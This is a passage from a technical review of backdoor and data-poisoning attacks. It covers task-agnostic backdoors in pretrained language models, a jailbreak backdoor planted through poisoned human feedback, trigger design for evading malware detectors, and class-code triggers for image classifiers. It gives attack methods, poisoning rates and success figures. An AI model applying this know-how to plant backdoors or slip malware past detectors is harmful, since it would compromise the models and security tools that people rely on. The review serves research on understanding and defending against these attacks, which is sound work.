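| Yelp | 5 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Yahoo | 10 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 15 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

With fifteen triggers, UOR-G covered seven of the ten Yahoo labels and nine of the fourteen DBpedia labels. This was much better than the other attacks but slightly worse than expected if triggers landed on labels at random. The comparison is slightly biased against UOR-G, because the random prediction assumes that every trigger works, while ALC counts only labels whose best trigger succeeds at least 90% of the time. Still, the results give no evidence that learned placement spreads triggers over many labels better than chance.

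Much of the improvement seems to come from more reliable triggers. On Yahoo, T-ASR rose from 56% for UOR to 94% for UOR-G, and ALC rose from 0.2 to 0.7, even though both versions spread out the vectors in the same way.

ALC is also much stricter than the coverage Shen and colleagues report, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. On Yahoo, POR-2 has an ALC of zero but an L-ASR of 24.14%. The best ASRs for the ten labels therefore add up to about 241%, and since none reaches 90%, at least three labels must contribute. Without a threshold, coverage would be 30% or more. By similar arithmetic, UOR-G's triggers on DBpedia could partly reach at least two labels beyond the nine that count as covered.

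The comparison with POR also has weaknesses. Du and colleagues planted UOR for 15 epochs (passes through the training texts) and searched for the best learning rate, but planted the baselines for five epochs at a fixed rate. A full set of POR-2 corners needs eight or sixteen triggers, but these runs used three, six or fifteen. The variation between runs is also unclear. Du and colleagues report averages of five repetitions, yet every ALC value they give corresponds to a whole number of labels. Shen and colleagues' ten-run averages include fractions of a label, as expected if different runs cover different numbers of labels.

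More fine-tuning may reduce coverage without destroying the triggers. SST-5 and Yelp both have five sentiment labels, but SST-5 has about 8,500 training texts and Yelp has 585,000. POR-1's T-ASR was almost 100% on both, while its ALC fell from 0.6 on SST-5 to 0.2 on Yelp, where all six triggers led to one label. The tasks differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence at best. The high T-ASR on Yelp does not fit Shen and colleagues' finding that 512,000 examples neutralised their attack. The number of trigger copies may explain some of the difference, since Du and colleagues inserted three into each text, while Shen and colleagues measured how many a text needed.

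### Other models and ways of adapting them

Du and colleagues repeated the experiments on BART, which can also generate text, and on XLNet, which learns to predict words in varying orders. They also adapted BERT with p-tuning and prompt-tuning, which learn extra input vectors for the new task. The table gives L-ASR across eleven classification tasks.

| Model and method | POR-2 | UOR | UOR-G |
|---|---|---|---|
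| BERT, fine-tuning | 48.0 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| BART, fine-tuning | 71.9 | 83.8 | 87.2 |
| XLNet, fine-tuning | 50.7 | 65.3 | 71.0 |
| BERT, p-tuning | 52.5 | 59.2 | 67.7 |
| BERT, prompt-tuning | 65.6 | 81.1 | 81.9 |

The BERT scores match the results for individual tasks only if each of the 50 labels in the eleven tasks has equal weight. DBpedia, with 14 labels, therefore counts seven times as much as a two-class task. This weighting suits a study of label coverage, but Yahoo and DBpedia together determine almost half of each score.

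UOR-G has the highest score in every row, but not on every task. On DBpedia with XLNet, searching for trigger words reduced ALC from 0.43 to 0.14. With p-tuning on Yelp, POR-2 covered all five labels, while UOR-G covered only three. BART was the easiest model to attack, and UOR covered 11 of the 14 DBpedia labels on it.

The attacks were less effective on tasks other than classifying whole texts. In a multiple-choice task with four options, a model backdoored with UOR-G picked the attacker's option 34% of the time, compared with 7% for a clean model. In named entity recognition, where the model labels each word as a person, place and so on, six triggers reached three additional classes out of nine.

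A backdoor planted for a particular task sometimes transferred almost as well as UOR's. Du and colleagues planted several older attacks using film reviews, then fine-tuned the models on SST-2 itself and five other two-class tasks. An attack that poisons the model's early layers averaged 95% over the six tasks, close to UOR's 99%. The other older attacks averaged between 13% and 55%. All these figures are for one label, and for UOR, Du and colleagues picked the best of the three triggers that produced it.

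### The disagreement about NeuBA

On SST-2, Zhang and colleagues report an ASR of 100% for one label and 93% for the other, or an L-ASR of 96.5%. Du and colleagues rebuilt NeuBA and measured an L-ASR of 7.01% on the same task, barely above the 4.91% of a clean BERT. Shen and colleagues tested Zhang and colleagues' public model and found an average ASR of 31.0% across its six triggers. One trigger reached 98.7%, and none of the others exceeded 30%.

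Reporting only the best trigger explains part of the gap with Shen and colleagues. The public model's best trigger works 98.7% of the time, so by that standard the model also does very well on at least one label. But Zhang and colleagues also say that most individual triggers succeeded close to 100% of the time, and results from the public model contradict this. Reporting only the best trigger also doesn't explain the result of Du and colleagues, because L-ASR already takes the best trigger for each label. An L-ASR of 7.01% over two labels means that even the best triggers succeeded on no more than about 14% of texts.

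The number of triggers explains the 7% L-ASR even less. Zhang and colleagues planted six triggers, and Du and colleagues planted three for the two-class tasks. Three working triggers have a 25% chance of all mapping to the same label, but even then L-ASR would be about 50%, so a figure of 7% means that the triggers themselves failed.

The choice of trigger words may matter more. For the two-class tasks, Du and colleagues appear to have used short letter strings, whereas Zhang and colleagues used rare symbols. For tasks with four or five labels, Du and colleagues seem to have used the same six symbols as Zhang and colleagues, and NeuBA's T-ASR rose to between 37% and 71%. The lower end is close to Shen and colleagues' 31%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ASR on Enron fell below 20% when the trigger words appeared in the fine-tuning data.

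Du and colleagues may also have trained the backdoor too little. Zhang and colleagues trained for 40,000 steps on batches of 160 texts, or 6.4 million texts. If the rebuilt version used the same 30,000 texts as UOR, five epochs would cover 150,000, or a few times that number if each text also appeared with triggers. Du and colleagues did not fine-tune the result more harshly, since they used the same learning rate as Zhang and colleagues and three epochs where Zhang and colleagues used five.

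Shen and colleagues did not have to retrain the public model, so insufficient training cannot explain its weakness. Their two rebuilt versions of NeuBA averaged 30.6% and 36.1%. The public model may have differed from the one in the published tables, or a single trigger at the start of a text may have been too weak for the texts they used.

In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended NeuBA's public code to image tasks with many classes. The attack's ASR was between 56% and 82% on a vision transformer, where Zhang and colleagues had reported 100% on two-class tasks. On ResNet-18 it was below 14%, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' warning that networks with batch normalisation resist the attack. In one task the ASR fell from 97% after two epochs of fine-tuning to 46% after twelve, so the result can depend heavily on when the victim stops fine-tuning.

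No published experiment changes these factors one at a time. Most plausibly, NeuBA can work very well, but different trigger words or a shorter training run can ruin it. The L-ASR of 7% probably makes NeuBA look weaker than it is, and so exaggerates UOR's advantage. All three groups that found NeuBA weak were presenting rival attacks, so they had little reason to improve it.

### Later task-agnostic attacks

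BERT, BART and XLNet are small and old by current standards, and the experiments above mostly use them as classifiers. Other researchers have changed the type of model, the trigger or the attacker's aim, but they usually haven't tried to target more labels.

BadPre has a simpler aim than NeuBA and POR, which were published in the same year. It trains BERT to fill in hidden words with random words when a trigger is present. Du and colleagues point out that this is meant to disrupt the model rather than to produce a particular label. The attacker can cause errors in many tasks but cannot control which errors occur.

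Other attacks target models that classify by completing a sentence. For example, the user might add "It was ___" to a review and treat "great" as positive and "terrible" as negative. The table that links these words to labels is called a verbalizer. Zhao and colleagues describe two such attacks, PPT and NOTABLE. PPT targets prompt-tuning, while NOTABLE works through verbalizers so that the backdoor transfers between tasks and prompt styles.

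Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to code models in *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*. They planted several triggers in models that users would later fine-tune to classify or generate code. "Multi-target" means that one model contains several backdoors with different effects, not that the attacker can obtain any output.

*SynGhost* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses sentence structures as triggers instead of words. An attacker activates the backdoor by rewriting the text to follow a certain grammatical pattern, for example by moving a subordinate clause to the front. Cheng, Du and colleagues argue that conspicuous trigger words make the earlier attacks too easy to detect, and that fixed vectors limit how widely those attacks apply. They planted five structures, using much the same losses as UOR. Different structures could interfere with each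 other, because rewriting a sentence also changes its style and meaning. To prevent this, they trained two extra classifiers on the model's intermediate layers, one to tell the structures apart and one to tell rewritten text from ordinary text.

Five structures can still reach at most five labels when used one at a time. Cheng and colleagues evaluated SynGhost on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks in which each classification task has two or three labels. High coverage on these tasks would be weak evidence of high coverage on tasks with ten or more labels.

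Wang and colleagues' attack on image models, TransTroj, comes closest to letting an attacker choose a label in advance. The attacker picks a class such as "sunflower" and downloads ten pictures of it. The attacker then computes a faint pattern that, when added to any image, makes the clean model represent it much like those pictures, and trains the model to increase the similarity. If a user later fine-tunes the model on a task that includes sunflowers, the model should label any image with the pattern "sunflower". The same pattern produced that label in three different tasks, with an attack success rate of at least 98.7% in each.

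Wang and colleagues argue that a pattern resembling the target class should last longer, because the user's own pictures of that class keep reinforcing the link between the two. This reverses the usual advice to choose rare triggers. In their tests, the attack success rate rarely moved by more than one point during 20 epochs.

The attacker must guess which classes will appear in the victim's task. Wang and colleagues also planted five triggers in one model, and all five had an ASR above 98%. But each trigger targeted a class in a different task, so the experiment demonstrates only one reachable class per task. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the measured coverage is 1%. The attacker could add a trigger for every likely class, but Wang and colleagues did not test how many triggers fit in one model.

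BadCSE is a similar method for text. As Du and colleagues describe it, it gives triggered texts the same vector as sentences the attacker has selected. They object that the attack then depends on the choice of sentences and cannot transfer to every task. An attacker could easily find sentences typical of a positive review, but the labels of a company's internal sorting system would be much harder to guess.

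### Backdoors in models that generate text

Label coverage is difficult to apply to chatbots, because they write text of any length instead of choosing from a list of labels. They also lack the small classifier that the vector attacks rely on. Zhang et al. and Shen et al. both left text generation to future work.

Research on generative models has instead applied "universal" to inputs. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a chatbot trained on human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The attacker is an annotator who writes harmful requests containing a secret word and marks the harmful answer as the better one. The chatbot can then learn to refuse harmful requests unless they contain the word.

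This backdoor is input-universal because the trigger word works on almost any request, including ones the attacker never submitted during training. The trigger changes only whether the model complies or refuses, so the attacker has a single target behaviour. The answers vary widely, but their content depends on the request.

For an attacker who wants harmful instructions from a chatbot, this control is more useful than a choice among a thousand labels, because the attacker can ask for any content. It doesn't help a spammer whose email has to keep its own text, because there the trigger alone must determine the label. A class-universal backdoor would need a different trigger for each answer and would have to produce that answer regardless of the rest of the input.

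Later work on large generative models has mostly studied one trigger and one behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, mainly studied a trigger that makes a model produce gibberish. They asked how much poisoned text an attacker needs as models grow, which concerns the attacker's access to training data rather than the number of outputs the attacker can choose between.

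## Experiments on malware detectors

The attacks on language models target labels that the attacker cannot know in advance. A malware author knows both labels of a typical detector and wants only "benign", so a "universal" malware backdoor is usually input-universal, meaning that its trigger can make the detector label any malicious program benign. Adding the trigger to a program without breaking it is hard.

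### What an attacker can change in a program

An odd word doesn't stop a spam email from working as spam, but a few altered bytes may make a program crash or run without doing the harm its author intended. The benign files used to put the trigger in the training set must also still look benign, or the vendor will label them as malware.

The attacker also has to work with whatever the detector measures. Many detectors turn a program into a list of numbers called features, such as the file's size or the permissions a phone app requests. Researchers can test a backdoor by editing these numbers directly, which they call a feature-space attack. A real attacker needs a problem-space attack, which means making a working program that produces the desired numbers when the detector processes it.

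An attacker who can edit a program may be able to control only a few of the features a detector uses. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) studied detectors trained on EMBER, a public dataset that describes each Windows program with 2,351 features. Most of these features come from hashing, which compresses a large set of items, such as all the text strings in a file, into a small number of counts. An attacker cannot easily work backwards from a desired count to a change in the program. Excluding the hashed features left 35, and removing those that could conflict with one another left 17 that the researchers' tool could set in Windows programs. They still had to abandon some files.

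On Android, Yang and colleagues set features by adding pieces of code taken from benign apps. They found suitable code for 2,171 of their detector's 10,000 features. Code added for one feature often switched on others, which could weaken the attack. They ran the altered malware in an emulator to check that it still worked.

Other detectors are neural networks that read a program's raw bytes and learn their own features. With these, the attacker has no list of features to edit and has to find bytes that the network will respond to but that the program doesn't need.

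### Triggers made from extracted features

Severi and colleagues worked in the clean-label setting, so their attacker poisoned only benign files and added the trigger to malware after training. They chose the trigger using SHAP values, which estimate how far each feature pushes a model towards one class or the other.

The researchers tried two strategies for choosing a trigger. The first selects influential features and gives them values that are rare or that the model associates with neither class, so that other training files have little effect on what the model learns about the trigger. The second copies a combination of values that many benign files share. This trigger looks more like ordinary benign data, but the poisoned files are a smaller share of the training files that contain it.

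The main target was LightGBM, a detector built from decision trees and trained on 600,000 files, half of them malicious. When 1% of the training files contained an eight-feature trigger, the detector missed more than 97% of malware with that trigger, while its accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1%. A neural network needed a larger trigger, and missed about 95% of triggered malware with 32 features and 99% with 128. These rates are based only on malware that the untampered detector had caught, so they aren't inflated by ordinary misses, as some of the language-model results were.

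Success fell sharply as Severi and colleagues made the attacker's position more realistic. All the results below are for LightGBM.

| Features the attacker can edit | Knowledge of the detector and its data | Training files poisoned | Triggered malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Full | 1% | over 97% |
| Any | No access to the detector | 1% | 82% |
| 17 | Can only query the detector | 1% | 55% |
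| 17 | No access to the detector, 20% of the data | 1% | 11% |
| 17 | No access to the detector, 20% of the data | 4% | 40% |

The rows also differ in trigger size and in the strategy for choosing the trigger, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each limit. But it suggests that a feature-space result of 97% is weak evidence of what an outsider could achieve with real files.

Some triggers caused a further problem for clean-label attacks, because an untampered neural network classified almost all benign files containing them as malicious. If a vendor's labelling tools did the same, the poisoned files would enter the training set as malware and train the detector to do the opposite of what the attacker wants. Triggers made by copying common benign values largely avoided this problem, because they barely changed how the untampered network classified benign files.

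Yang and colleagues later tested this blending strategy. On a Windows detector, it hid 82.7% of triggered malware using the 17 editable features and a poisoning rate of 4%. On their Android detector, it hid 33.7% with 30 features and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and 89.1% with 80 features and a rate of 4%. The method therefore worked for other researchers too, but a high success rate required a high poisoning rate.

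*Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* describes an attack that needs far fewer poisoned files. Malware features often have a huge range of possible values, such as 0 to 65,535, but real programs use few of them. This leaves large regions of the feature space with almost no training examples. The attacker builds the trigger from values in these regions, where a few poisoned files can determine what the model learns. The poison has less influence where many real programs share a value, because the model has to fit those programs too.

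The attack also selects which benign files to poison by measuring how poorly each one fits its class. This probably helps because a model already classifies a typical benign file correctly without the trigger, so it learns little about the trigger from that file. It is more likely to learn to use the trigger as evidence when the file is unusual. Consistent with this, *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* reports that the quality of poisoned files matters more than their number, and that adding poorly chosen ones can weaken the attack.

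The experiments covered Windows programs, Android apps and PDF files. Accuracy on malware containing the trigger fell to nearly 0% when the attacker had altered 0.01% of the benign class. If that share refers to the 300,000 benign training files in EMBER, the attacker altered 30 files, compared with the 6,000 that Severi and colleagues used at their 1% rate. The paper reports a minimum of one poisoned file for EMBER and ten for the Android dataset.

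These numbers make poisoning look far easier than the earlier work did, but they assume a well-informed attacker who, even in the transfer tests, knew which features the detector uses. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* says that this may be impractical and suggests planting several backdoors based on different features. Commercial vendors have little reason to publish their feature lists, so the assumption that the attacker knows the features may matter more than the number of poisoned files.

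### Triggers made from raw bytes

An attacker does not need to know a feature list to backdoor a network that reads bytes directly, but simple triggers can fail on such networks. D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2023) attacked two of them, MalConv and AvastNet, in *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*. Their first trigger was a fixed sequence of random bytes, similar to the image patches used by Gu and colleagues.

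When the attacker could add these bytes to malware and label it benign, both networks learned the backdoor. With clean labels, MalConv never learned it properly, whatever the poisoning rate or trigger length. AvastNet partly learned it, but only at poisoning rates that D'Onghia and colleagues call unrealistic. They link the failure to the networks' pooling layers, which pass fewer features to later layers.

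The next attack used a latent trigger, which is a pattern in the features the network computes rather than in the file. Many different byte sequences can produce the same pattern, so triggered files don't need to share any particular bytes. This resembles the vector attacks on language models, except that the attacker doesn't control the network's weights. The attacker instead has to use poisoned files to train the later layers to associate the pattern with the "benign" label.

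When the attacker had complete knowledge of MalConv, the attack needed 32 poisoned files in an update of 32,000, and the retrained network missed all 4,000 triggered malware samples in the test set. Less knowledge could reduce the attack's success, since attackers can't aim for a pattern in features they can't compute.

D'Onghia and colleagues preferred to poison benign files that the current detector wrongly flags as malware. They reasoned that a vendor is more likely to add such files to its training data, and that a large error changes the network more during training. Using ordinary benign files instead made the backdoor only slightly less effective. The approach relies on the vendor noticing its mistake and labelling the files as benign, because poisoned files labelled as malware would hinder the attack.

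*Universal backdoor attack on deep neural networks for malware detection* (2023) also uses byte sequences as triggers, but chooses them more carefully. The attacker picks a target label and trains a network on files with that label. Class activation mapping then scores how strongly each part of a file supports the label. The attacker takes the highest-scoring sequence as the trigger and inserts it where it brings the file closer to the target class in a chosen feature space.

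On three convolutional networks, the attack had an average success rate of 89.58% and reduced clean accuracy by 2.25%. If the reduction is in percentage points, a vendor testing 10,000 clean files would see about 225 additional errors. The loss is more than twenty times the 0.1% limit that Severi and colleagues report for LightGBM, and a vendor comparing the new detector with the old one might well notice it.

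These figures come from the abstract of *Universal backdoor attack on deep neural networks for malware detection*, which doesn't give the dataset, the poisoning rate or the number of classes. The phrase "chosen target label" would fit either a two-class detector or a classifier with many malware families. Even if there are many families, the abstract gives no evidence that an attacker can steer one trained model towards several of them, so it doesn't support a claim of class-universality.

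It is also unclear who controls the training labels. If the attacker can label malware as benign, the result agrees with D'Onghia and colleagues, whose fixed byte triggers worked under that condition. If the labels are clean, influential bytes must work far better than random ones. Some of the success may also not come from poisoning, because bytes typical of benign files may push an untampered network towards "benign". Separating the two effects would require testing malware with the same trigger on a clean network. It is also unclear whether the altered malware still works. According to the abstract, the original functions are preserved "to a large extent", which is weaker evidence than a test showing that every file still runs.

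### Why an attacker may want less universality

Yang and colleagues based their attack, Jigsaw Puzzle, on the observation that a malware author gains little from hiding other people's malware. Its trigger is meant to hide one author's programs, or one family of related malware, and let the detector catch all other malware.

The attack relies on the features that members of a family have in common. The trigger should supply just enough additional evidence to make the detector answer "benign" when those shared features are present. On other malware, the trigger alone should not be enough. To find such a trigger, the attacker minimises

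λ₁·L(T*, benign) + λ₂·L(R*, malicious) + λ₃·L(B*, benign) + λ₄·(trigger size)

T* is triggered malware from the protected family, R* is all other malware with the trigger, and B* is benign files with the trigger. L measures how far the detector's answers are from the ones the attacker wants. The λ values weight each aim, and Yang and colleagues gave the protected family five times the weight of the other two groups.

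An attacker can't evaluate a trigger without a detector that has already been poisoned with it. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a local detector and alternated between improving the trigger and retraining the detector on files that carried it. The attacker then discards the local detector and submits only benign files that carry the trigger to the vendor.

The experiments tested the attack on 134,759 benign Android apps and 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families. The attacker poisoned 100 benign files, or 0.1% of the training set. The table gives feature-space results for six of the ten randomly chosen families.

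| Protected family | Apps in the family | Protected malware missed | Other malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadbolt | 210 | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74.2% | 12.3% |
| Mobisec | 48 | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Kuguo | 2,845 | 96.8% | 41.2% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Cussul | 117 | 91.6% | 66.3% |

The trigger usually hid the chosen family, but its effect on other malware varied a lot. Leadbolt's backdoor was highly selective. Cussul's also hid two-thirds of all other malware, so it was closer to a universal backdoor that works better on one family. Yang and colleagues found that Cussul and Tencentprotect share many features with other malware, which makes a selective trigger harder to find. The Airpush samples that the detector still caught tended to have too many malicious features for a small trigger to outweigh.

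The backdoor was also less selective when the attacker knew less. Against a different type of detector, the Leadbolt trigger hid only 20.2% of its family at the usual poisoning rate. Five times as much poison raised this to 75.5%, but the share of other malware that escaped detection rose from 6.4% to 45.8%. In working apps, the backdoor stayed selective for six of the ten families. For the other four, side effects of the added code made the trigger hide other malware too, until Yang and colleagues adjusted the attack.

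For comparison, Yang and colleagues planted an ordinary universal backdoor, with a trigger made from the 10 to 20 features most typical of benign apps. It hid 99.98% of malware carrying the trigger, regardless of family. That success rate is higher than the selective backdoor's, but they argue that a selective backdoor requires less change to the model and therefore less poisoned data. Many defences also assume that a trigger affects a whole class, which a selective backdoor's trigger does not, and the selective backdoor was much harder to detect in their tests.

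Jigsaw Puzzle appears to need less poison than the older method of Severi and colleagues, but other differences between the two could explain part of the gap in their results. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, Jigsaw Puzzle hid between 79% and 93% of the protected malware in tests with working apps from three malware families, while the older method hid 33.7% of all malware. Jigsaw Puzzle could use 2,171 features, while the older method could use only 309 and chose its trigger without retraining a local detector.

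*Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* describes an even narrower attack from earlier work by Shapira and others, in which the attacker protects one particular malicious file by poisoning the benign files that most resemble it. All these attacks have the same target class and differ only in how many inputs the trigger should work on. The 400 families in Yang and colleagues' experiment are therefore possible groups of inputs to hide, not labels the detector can give.

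### Universal evasion without poisoning

An attacker may be able to hide many malware files without a backdoor by using a universal adversarial perturbation. This is a single change that causes errors on many inputs to a model trained without tampering. In *Realizable Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware*, Labaca-Castro, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) looked for perturbations that work against Windows and Android detectors.

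A linear detector gives each feature a weight, so the attacker can simply add the absent features whose weights point most strongly towards "benign". For neural networks, Labaca-Castro and colleagues averaged over many malware samples to find the features with the greatest effect on the output. They allowed the attacker only to add features, since removing one might break the program.

When attackers had complete knowledge of the detector, adding at most 20 features made it miss over 95% of malware in every feature-space test. The Windows detectors used 22,761 features and the Android detectors used 5,000. One shared change worked about as well as changes tailored to each file, especially against the linear detectors, because malware rarely contains the most benign-looking features. Attackers who designed the change on a linear model and used it against a neural network needed about 80 added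 features on Android to exceed an 80% success rate.

These results make the backdoor experiments harder to interpret, because a backdoor's success rate can include malware that the trigger would have hidden even without poisoning. Yang and colleagues made their universal trigger from the features most typical of benign apps, and one strategy of Severi and colleagues also favours such features. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* notes that triggers chosen by that strategy have some effect without poisoning. Yang and colleagues ranked the features with a linear model but attacked a neural network, and the weak transfer from linear models to neural networks suggests that poisoning still caused much of their baseline's success.

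A universal perturbation exploits a weakness that the detector already has, so the attacker doesn't need to influence training, but the defender can look for the weakness and train against it. Labaca-Castro and colleagues did this and limited a fully informed Android attack to about 20% success, though detection of ordinary malware fell by about 3%. A backdoor attacker has to get poisoned files into the training set first, but can then create a new weakness around an unusual pattern, which the defender would have less reason to look for.

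### Choosing among malware families

Some classifiers sort malware into families, which are groups of programs with shared code or authors. Because these classifiers can have many classes, a class-universal backdoor in one would go beyond the attacks above. A classifier for the 400 families in Yang and colleagues' dataset, for example, would have 159,600 ordered pairs of true and target family. An attacker might use such a backdoor to mislead investigators about who wrote a program or how to respond to it. But a file assigned to the wrong family is still labelled malware, so choosing the family is presumably less useful to most malware authors than reliably getting a file labelled benign.

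A brief search of work up to 2026 found no attack that can target every family in a multi-class malware classifier, though it may have missed one. The attacks it found that let the attacker choose any class, such as *Marksman Backdoor* (2022), were on image classifiers.

Two malware studies are relevant to the question but don't answer it. *Data-free backdoor approach in Malware Image Classification Models* (Agarwal, Alomayri and colleagues, 2025) attacks classifiers that treat malware as images. The attacker has no access to the original training data and builds a substitute from public malware collections. The attack aims for "targeted misclassifications", which need not mean that the attacker can choose any class. Di Cesare's (2022) thesis on backdoors in pretrained malware detectors describes a hidden function that allows "an arbitrary network output" when the trigger is present. This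 is a weight-supply attack, but a detector with two classes has only two possible outputs.

Extending existing poisoning methods to every family would take many poisoned files. In the clean-label setting, the attacker has to put a family's trigger in genuine malware from that family, and the vendor has to label that malware correctly. Families in Yang and colleagues' dataset contain 37 apps on average, and some contain only one. If each family needed its own 100 poisoned files, as many as Jigsaw Puzzle used for its single target class, the attacker would need 40,000 malicious files, almost three times as many as the whole dataset contains. The attacker could use fewer only if poisoned files for one family also strengthened the triggers for others.

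## Experiments on image classifiers, and the comparison across fields

Schneider and colleagues found that a poisoned image aimed at one class of an image classifier can also strengthen the triggers for other classes. Their attack worked on most of 1,000 classes with two poisoned images per class. The estimate of 40,000 poisoned files for 400 malware families doesn't allow for this effect, because it assumes that every family needs its own supply.

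### A trigger that encodes the class

The victim in this attack trains a classifier from scratch on labelled pictures collected from the web. The attacker can change some of the pictures and their labels but never sees the victim's model. Instead, the attacker downloads a public classifier, called the surrogate, and uses it to work out which classes resemble each other:

1. The attacker passes 25 images of each class through the surrogate and records the vector it computes just before choosing a label.
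2. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) reduces each vector to 30 numbers. LDA finds the directions along which the classes differ most, relative to the spread within each class.
3. The attacker averages these numbers within each class to get a class mean m(y), then averages the class means to find their centre c.
4. Each of the 30 numbers becomes one bit of the class's code:

bᵢ(y) = 1 if mᵢ(y) > cᵢ, and 0 otherwise

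The trigger displays this code. In the patch version, it is a grid of 30 black or white squares in the corner that covers 3.8% of the image. In the blended version, the attacker divides the image into 30 rectangles and tints each one with one of two colours. The attacker puts a class's code on a few randomly chosen images, relabels them as that class and returns them to the training set. Once the victim's model is in use, the attacker can add any class's code to any picture.

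Because the codes come from the surrogate's features, similar classes share many bits. Suppose there were only three bits, standing for fur, wheels and water. "Husky" would be 100, "canoe" 001 and "otter" 101. A model that had learned the first two codes would already have been trained on both of the 1s in the third. The directions that LDA finds need not have such clear meanings, but the model can reuse what it learns about each square in the same way.

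Part of the benefit of shared codes probably comes from repeating the same squares across more poisoned images. If the attacker gives each of 1,000 classes an unrelated pattern and poisons 2,000 images, each pattern appears in only two images. With shared codes, if each bit is 1 for about half the classes, every square appears in black in about 1,000 images and in white in about 1,000.

### Results for 1,000 to 6,000 classes

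For comparison, Schneider and colleagues also gave each class a random patch unrelated to the class's features. The table shows the average ASR over all classes for the patch triggers. The first three rows use ImageNet-1K, and the others use larger selections of classes from the full ImageNet collection.

| Classes | Poisoned images | Images per class | Share of training set | Shared codes | Independent patches |
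|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 6 | 0.40% | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 3 | 0.22% | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 12,000 | 2 | 0.15% | 47.31% | 0.02% |

Schneider and colleagues report in their abstract that they can control models with "up to 6,000 classes" while poisoning 0.15% of the data. Those figures come from the last row of the table, where the attack failed more often than it succeeded. The result is still striking, because a trigger with no effect would succeed about 0.02% of the time. If the model ignores the trigger, it gives each image the same label whichever class the attacker wanted, so the average success rate over K target classes is 1/K. By this standard, the independent patches had no effect in three of the six rows.

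The number of poisoned images per class doesn't fully determine the result. Two images per class gave 80.1% with 1,000 classes and 47.31% with 6,000. The experiments also used different networks, surrogates and training lengths, so the number of classes may not have caused the drop. But the drop fits poorly with what Schneider and colleagues expect, which is that larger datasets will need a smaller share of poisoned data.

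Independent patches worked every time with eight poisoned images per class, or 0.62% of the dataset. Schneider and colleagues estimate that giving every class the hundreds of poisoned images typical of single-class attacks would mean poisoning over 10% of the dataset. Shared codes therefore reduce the amount of poison by perhaps a factor of two to four on ImageNet-1K. This reduction matters most when the attacker can place only a few images per class.

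Another weakness of independent patches is that the model learned them only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to overfit. It then learned either all of them or almost none. A victim who stopped training earlier would avoid the backdoor by accident. The model learned the shared codes gradually, alongside its ordinary task, so stopping early enough to avoid them would also lower clean accuracy. Neither attack reduced clean accuracy at the end of training. An untampered network scored 68.49%, and the networks with patch backdoors scored between 68.89% and 69.43%.

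Blended triggers needed more poisoned images. With shared codes, their attack success rate was 0.4% at 2,000 poisoned images, 74.9% at 5,000 and 92.9% at 8,000. Independent blended triggers stayed at 0.1% at all three levels.

### Why some classes remain out of reach

The average of 80.1% hides large differences between classes. With 2,000 poisoned images, the median class had an ASR of 98%, but at least one class had an ASR of zero. The language-model experiments measured label coverage, the share of classes whose trigger works at least 90% of the time. By that measure, these figures imply coverage between 50% and about 86%. With 5,000 poisoned images, the median rose to 100%, but at least one class still had an ASR of zero.

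Schneider and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to codes that are too short to distinguish every class. If two classes have the same code, the attacker's triggered image is the same for both, and the model can give only one answer. Thirty bits allow more than a billion codes, so if the attacker assigned codes to 1,000 classes at random, the chance that any two would match would be about one in 2,000. But the attacker derives the codes from features, so similar classes get similar codes. This helps the model learn the triggers, but very similar classes can fall on the same side of the centre in all 30 directions and get identical codes.

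Code length can't be the whole explanation, because the same 30 bits worked better with 2,000 classes than with 1,000. The ASR was about 4.3 percentage points short of perfect with 1,000 classes and about 0.25 points short with 2,000. For the larger datasets, Schneider and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, as the surrogate instead of a small ResNet. CLIP's features may separate similar classes better. If so, an attacker could improve the attack by choosing a better surrogate, without adding bits or poisoned images.

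### Inter-class poison transferability

Schneider and colleagues call the effect behind their attack inter-class poison transferability. Take two sets of classes, A and B, with no class in common. Poison transfers between them if raising the average ASR on A also raises the average ASR on B:

average ASR over A increases ⟹ average ASR over B increases

To test this, they gave each of the 100 ImageNet classes in B exactly one poisoned image, then added more and more poisoned images for the other 900 classes, which made up A. The average ASR on B rose from almost nothing to over 70%. With independent patches, adding poisoned images for A made no difference to the ASR on B.

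A second test kept the total at 4,600 poisoned images but concentrated the ones for A in fewer classes. The ASR on B fell only from 72.77% when A contained 900 classes to 67.72% when it contained 100, with about 45 poisoned images each. An attacker who can tamper with one part of a dataset could therefore strengthen triggers for classes in other parts.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that protecting even one class requires protecting the whole dataset. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because every class in B still had one poisoned image. A victim who carefully checked every picture labelled with a sensitive class would remove that image. The trigger might still work, since the model could learn all of its squares from other classes, but the experiment didn't test this.

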